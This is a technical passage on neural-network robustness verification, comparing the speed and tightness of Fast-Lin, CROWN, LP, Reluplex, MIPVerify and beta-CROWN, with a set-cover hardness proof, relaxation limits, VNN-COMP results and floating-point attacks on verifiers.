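| MNIST 2 × [1024], ℓ1 | 4.47 (48.1 s) | 3.88 (139 ms) | −13% | −7% |
| MNIST 3 × [1024], ℓ∞ | 0.0243 (52.7 s) | 0.0222 (1.12 s) | −9% | +6% |
| MNIST 3 × [1024], ℓ2 | 0.497 (714 s) | 0.439 (906 ms) | −12% | +2% |
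| MNIST 3 × [1024], ℓ1 | 2.92 (109 s) | 2.60 (863 ms) | −11% | +3% |

Fast-Lin certifies a radius 9 to 16% smaller than LP's and runs 47 to 1,500 times faster. The speedup is largest for ℓ2 balls, because their quadratic constraint slows LP. On the two-layer network, LP takes nine times as long in ℓ2 as in ℓ∞, while Fast-Lin only has to compute a different dual norm.

With three layers, CROWN-Ada certifies larger radii than LP in all three norms. It can do so because LP uses Fast-Lin's bounds for the hidden layers, whereas CROWN-Ada computes tighter ones. An LP that used CROWN-Ada's bounds would be at least as tight as CROWN-Ada. Tighter bounds on hidden neurons therefore help more here than solving the last step optimally.

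Fast-Lin's ℓ∞ speedup over LP falls from a factor of 133 with two layers to 47 with three. A two-layer network has no hidden layer that needs a full backward pass, so Fast-Lin processes only the single row of the margin. The third layer adds products of large matrices, and Fast-Lin's time rises by a factor of 7, compared with 2.5 for LP.

Fast-Lin's speed advantage over LP is larger when the certificate must hold against all other classes. On the three-layer network in ℓ∞, Fast-Lin computed the untargeted radius in 0.9 seconds. LP took 227 seconds, more than four times as long as it took for one random target class.

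### Where the headline factors come from

Weng and colleagues calculate each speed factor for whichever of their two methods gave the larger radius, so the factor of 33 is for Fast-Lip. On the MNIST 2 × [1024] network in the ℓ1 norm, with the runner-up class as the target, Fast-Lip took 1.17 seconds and LP took 38.9. Fast-Lin took 0.117 seconds, about 330 times faster than LP, but its radius was 13% smaller than LP's.

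The factor of 14,000 comes from the toy network 3 × [20] in ℓ1 with random rivals, where Fast-Lin took 5.56 milliseconds and LP-Full took 82 seconds, a factor of 14,742. The abstract gives the range for "larger networks", but the highest factor on any of those is 3,305, for 2 × [1024] in ℓ2 with the runner-up as rival. In ℓ∞, the factors for a single rival on the larger networks are between 42 and 172.

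The 10,000-fold speedup over Reluplex is a minimum. It comes from the 2 × [20] network with random target classes, where Reluplex takes 38 seconds and the linear-bound method takes 3.25 milliseconds, a factor of about 11,700. On the 3 × [20] network with the least likely class as the target, the factor is almost seven million.

According to the abstract, the methods also produce results for networks of more than 10,000 neurons "within tens of seconds". On the CIFAR 6 × [2048] network, Fast-Lin took 37 seconds per image in ℓ∞ and about a minute in the other norms.

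### What CROWN-Ada costs

According to Zhang and colleagues, CROWN-Ada takes less than twice as long as Fast-Lin. They timed both methods again on a different processor, so only the times within their paper are comparable. Seconds per image for random rivals in ℓ∞ were:

| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN-Ada | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2 × [1024] | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.9 |
| MNIST 3 × [1024] | 0.782 | 1.37 | 1.8 |
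| MNIST 4 × [1024] | 1.53 | 3.57 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR 5 × [2048] | 19.6 | 36.7 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR 6 × [2048] | 28.1 | 49.3 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR 7 × [1024] | 8.98 | 16.7 | 1.9 |

The claim holds on five of the six networks but fails on MNIST 4 × [1024], where the ratio is 2.3 in ℓ∞ and 2.1 in ℓ2. The two-layer network has no hidden layer that needs CROWN's separate backward passes, so computing the larger radius takes no extra time there.

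Both methods run in O(m²n³) time, so the ratio of their running times should stay near two on larger networks too. The difference is small compared with the time an LP takes.

### A lower bound against an exact answer

Fast-Lin and LP both compute lower bounds, so their times and radii are directly comparable. Reluplex instead determines whether a given radius is safe. For example, if an image has an exact radius of 0.078 and Fast-Lin certifies 0.031, about the averages for 2 × [20], Reluplex can prove that the network is safe at a radius of 0.05 and can produce an adversarial example at 0.1. Fast-Lin fails to certify either radius, and its result doesn't distinguish the safe radius from the unsafe one. More computing time would not help, because Fast-Lin's relaxation is too loose.

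The speedup is therefore meaningful only for cases that Fast-Lin can resolve. A better test would fix a radius and count how many images each method resolves within a time limit, as later competitions do.

Reluplex was also poorly suited to this task. Katz and colleagues had applied it to networks with five inputs, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2019) later presented MIPVerify, an exact solver that found minimum adversarial distortions two to three orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier solvers.

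MIPVerify uses the mixed-integer encoding and gets much of its speed from the work it does before the search. It first bounds every neuron by interval arithmetic, then uses more computation to bound the neurons that still appear unstable. Each neuron found to be stable removes one 0-or-1 variable, which could have doubled the number of cases.

For one MNIST classifier, MIPVerify found adversarial examples within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. It also handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, but these were trained for robustness, which leaves few neurons unstable, and an ordinarily trained network of that size would be much harder to verify.

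If the same improvement applied to 3 × [20], Reluplex's 11.6 hours would shrink to between 40 seconds and 7 minutes, and Fast-Lin would still be at least 6,800 times faster. More importantly, exact solvers were no longer limited to networks with fewer than 100 neurons.

### Why no fast method can always be close

Weng and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for ℓ1 perturbations of ReLU networks with n neurons, where o(1) vanishes as n grows. A method has approximation ratio α if, on every network, the exact radius is at most α times the radius the method certifies. The abstract gives the ratio as 0.99 ln n.

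The proof starts from set cover, the problem of finding the smallest number of sets from a given list that together contain all n elements of a universe. Earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates this number within (1 − o(1)) ln n unless P = NP. The proof turns any set-cover problem into a network whose exact radius is the size of the smallest cover, so a good approximation of the radius would also be a good approximation of that size.

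The construction is simplest if every input must be 0 or 1:

- Input u_j is 1 if the cover includes set j, and 0 if it does not.
- Hidden unit i computes v_i = 1 − ReLU(1 − s_i), where s_i is the sum of u_j over all sets that contain element i. It outputs 1 if the chosen sets cover element i and 0 otherwise.
- The output is ReLU(v_1 + … + v_n − n + 1), which is 1 if the sets cover every element and 0 otherwise.

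The original input is all zeros, so the output starts at 0. Adding a set to the cover changes one input by 1, which adds 1 to the ℓ1 distance. The smallest ℓ1 distance that switches the output therefore equals the number of sets in the smallest cover.

For example, let the universe be {1, 2, 3} and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Any single set leaves one element uncovered, so two of the v_i are 1 and the output is ReLU(2 − 3 + 1) = 0. Any two sets cover all three elements, so the output is 1 and the exact radius is 2.

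This construction fails for real-valued inputs. Setting all three inputs to 1/2 makes every s_i equal to 1 and switches the output at an ℓ1 distance of only 1.5. The paper therefore adds a gate to each input that gives a positive value only when the input exceeds 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of sets. An adversarial example must then raise the input for every set in some cover above that threshold.

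The paper uses n for the number of neurons in the theorem but for the size of the universe in the proof. The gates, and the maxima and minima that combine them, need extra ReLUs, so if n counts every ReLU, the constant in front of the logarithm may be smaller. The ratio still grows logarithmically as long as the number of neurons is polynomial in the size of the universe.

Fast-Lin runs in polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP, its ℓ1 radius must fall short of the exact one by more than this ratio on some networks. Those networks may not resemble trained classifiers, so the theorem doesn't explain the gaps measured on MNIST and CIFAR. It also doesn't cover ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

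It also doesn't guarantee that Fast-Lin gets within a factor of ln n. The earlier network that passes a single number through unchanged is a counterexample, because each layer reduces Fast-Lin's certified radius by a third. With ten hidden layers of two neurons each, n is 20 and ln n is about 3, but the exact radius is 58 times the certified one. The example applies to ℓ1 because all three norms are the same for a single input.

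### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

The theorem does not settle whether a tighter convex relaxation would do much better on trained networks, but the toy results suggest that the triangle relaxation would not. On 2 × [20] with random rivals, the gap between Fast-Lin's radius and the exact one is 0.0468. LP-Full, which uses the triangle relaxation for every neuron and solves every linear program exactly, reduces that gap by only 0.0010, or 2%. On 3 × [20], it reduces the gap by 4%.

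Salman and colleagues (2019) tested this on a much larger scale in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that Fast-Lin, CROWN, Wong and Kolter's dual and similar verifiers fit into one framework, in which each activation function gets its own convex relaxation. No verifier in the framework can give a better bound than an LP with the tightest relaxation of every neuron, computed layer by layer as in LP-Full. Solving these LPs for a range of MNIST and CIFAR networks, some trained normally and others robustly, took them more than 22 CPU-years.

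Solving the single-neuron relaxation optimally did not significantly narrow the gap between the existing fast verifiers and PGD attacks. On the toy networks, Reluplex gives the exact radius, so weak attacks cannot explain the gap. For other networks, the result is strong evidence that better bounding lines or better solvers cannot make a single-neuron relaxation tight.

In the earlier example, h = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1) has a true minimum of 0 but an LP minimum of −0.75. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, the first neuron's output z1 is never smaller than the second's, z2, and the condition z1 ≥ z2 gives the exact minimum. The LP relaxation omits this condition because each triangle relates a neuron's output only to that neuron's own input.

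Verifiers can get past this limit by adding conditions that link several neurons, known as cutting planes, or by splitting the problem into cases. For h, one split on the second neuron is enough. If that neuron is off, h is a single ReLU, and a lower line of slope 0 gives h ≥ 0. If it is on, a lower line of slope 1 for the first neuron gives h ≥ 2x2 + 2, which is also at least 0 in the ball. Bound propagation with these slopes therefore proves the exact minimum, which the LP misses without a split.

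### Fast bounds inside complete verifiers

Branch and bound makes such splits repeatedly and may need thousands of bounds for one image. The speed of each bound therefore matters at least as much as its tightness, since a slightly loose bound adds some splits but slow computation delays every case.

When a case fixes a neuron as off, plain CROWN bound propagation replaces the neuron's output with 0 but does not use the fact that its input must be at most 0, so Xu and colleagues' verifier still needed to solve an occasional LP.

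*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this by adding the missing condition for each split to the lower bound, with an adjustable multiplier β ≥ 0. If a case requires y ≤ 0, then βy is never positive in that case, so adding βy to a valid lower bound gives another valid lower bound. If a case requires y ≥ 0, β-CROWN subtracts βy instead. Gradient steps adjust the multipliers along with the slopes, and the lower bound is valid after every step.

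Take the earlier function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). In the contradictory case where the first neuron is off and the second is on, the output becomes −x, and plain bound propagation gives a lower bound of −1. Because the first neuron is off only when x ≤ 0, β-CROWN may use the lower bound −x + βx. With β = 1, this is 0 for every x, which matches the function's true value. If the margin were this function plus 0.5, the βx term would raise the lower bound from −0.5 to 0.5, and the proof would succeed.

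Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound with β-CROWN was up to three orders of magnitude faster than LP-based versions. Part of this gain comes from graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once because the computation consists mainly of matrix products. General-purpose LP solvers are much harder to parallelise this way.

The method became the core of α,β-CROWN, which won the international verification competition VNN-COMP in 2021. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN also came first among the 13 tools in the July 2026 edition. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List and Université Paris-Saclay, came third.

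The current verifier combines most of the ideas discussed so far. According to its developers, it uses linear bound propagation with optimised slopes in all layers, β-CROWN for the splits, cutting planes for conditions that link neurons, and GenBaB for activation functions other than ReLU. On smaller networks, it also uses mixed-integer programming, with l and u from optimised bound propagation, which began as a fast alternative to such exact solvers.

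The competition measures something different from the 2018 speed tables. A tool gets 10 points for each property it correctly proves or refutes, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout or for extra speed. The organisers weight all benchmarks equally and let each team choose among several cloud machines of equal cost. First place means that α,β-CROWN did best at proving or refuting properties within the time limits, using a graphics processor and settings chosen by its own developers. The ranking does not give a speed ratio over an LP or an exact radius for each image.

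### Certificates and floating-point arithmetic

Fast-Lin, CROWN and MIPVerify all ignore rounding errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) showed that an adversary can exploit such errors.

"Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error" presents attacks on a complete verifier, MIPVerify, and an incomplete one, CROWN. The attack on MIPVerify takes a trained network and searches for images close to the limit of what the solver can certify. Some of these images had adversarial examples within the ball that MIPVerify had certified as safe. The attack on CROWN constructs a network whose architecture and weights make the verifier return a false certificate.

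Incomplete verifiers have some accidental protection against rounding errors. CROWN's certified radius is usually far below the exact one, so a small rounding error rarely makes a certificate wrong. An exact solver has no such margin. CROWN's protection disappears if someone designs the network to magnify rounding errors. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, the numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 comes out as 0 when x is 1. A network with such large constants can behave very differently from its mathematical description.

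Jia and Rinard conclude that a reliable verifier must either model rounding in both the network and its own calculations or allow for it conservatively, as DeepZ does for its own bounds. The α,β-CROWN entry for 2026 lists ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 to address a related problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a property's constraints by a small tolerance. According to Ladner and colleagues, one tool could therefore prove the original property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version, and both answers would count as correct. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output meets the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the result no longer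 counts against a tool that proved the property.

The new rule makes the judging reproducible, but the reference run uses rounded arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples very close to the boundary may still be valid or invalid depending on exactly how the network is run. The rule also checks only counterexamples, so a false certificate goes unnoticed in the competition unless another tool finds an input that refutes it.
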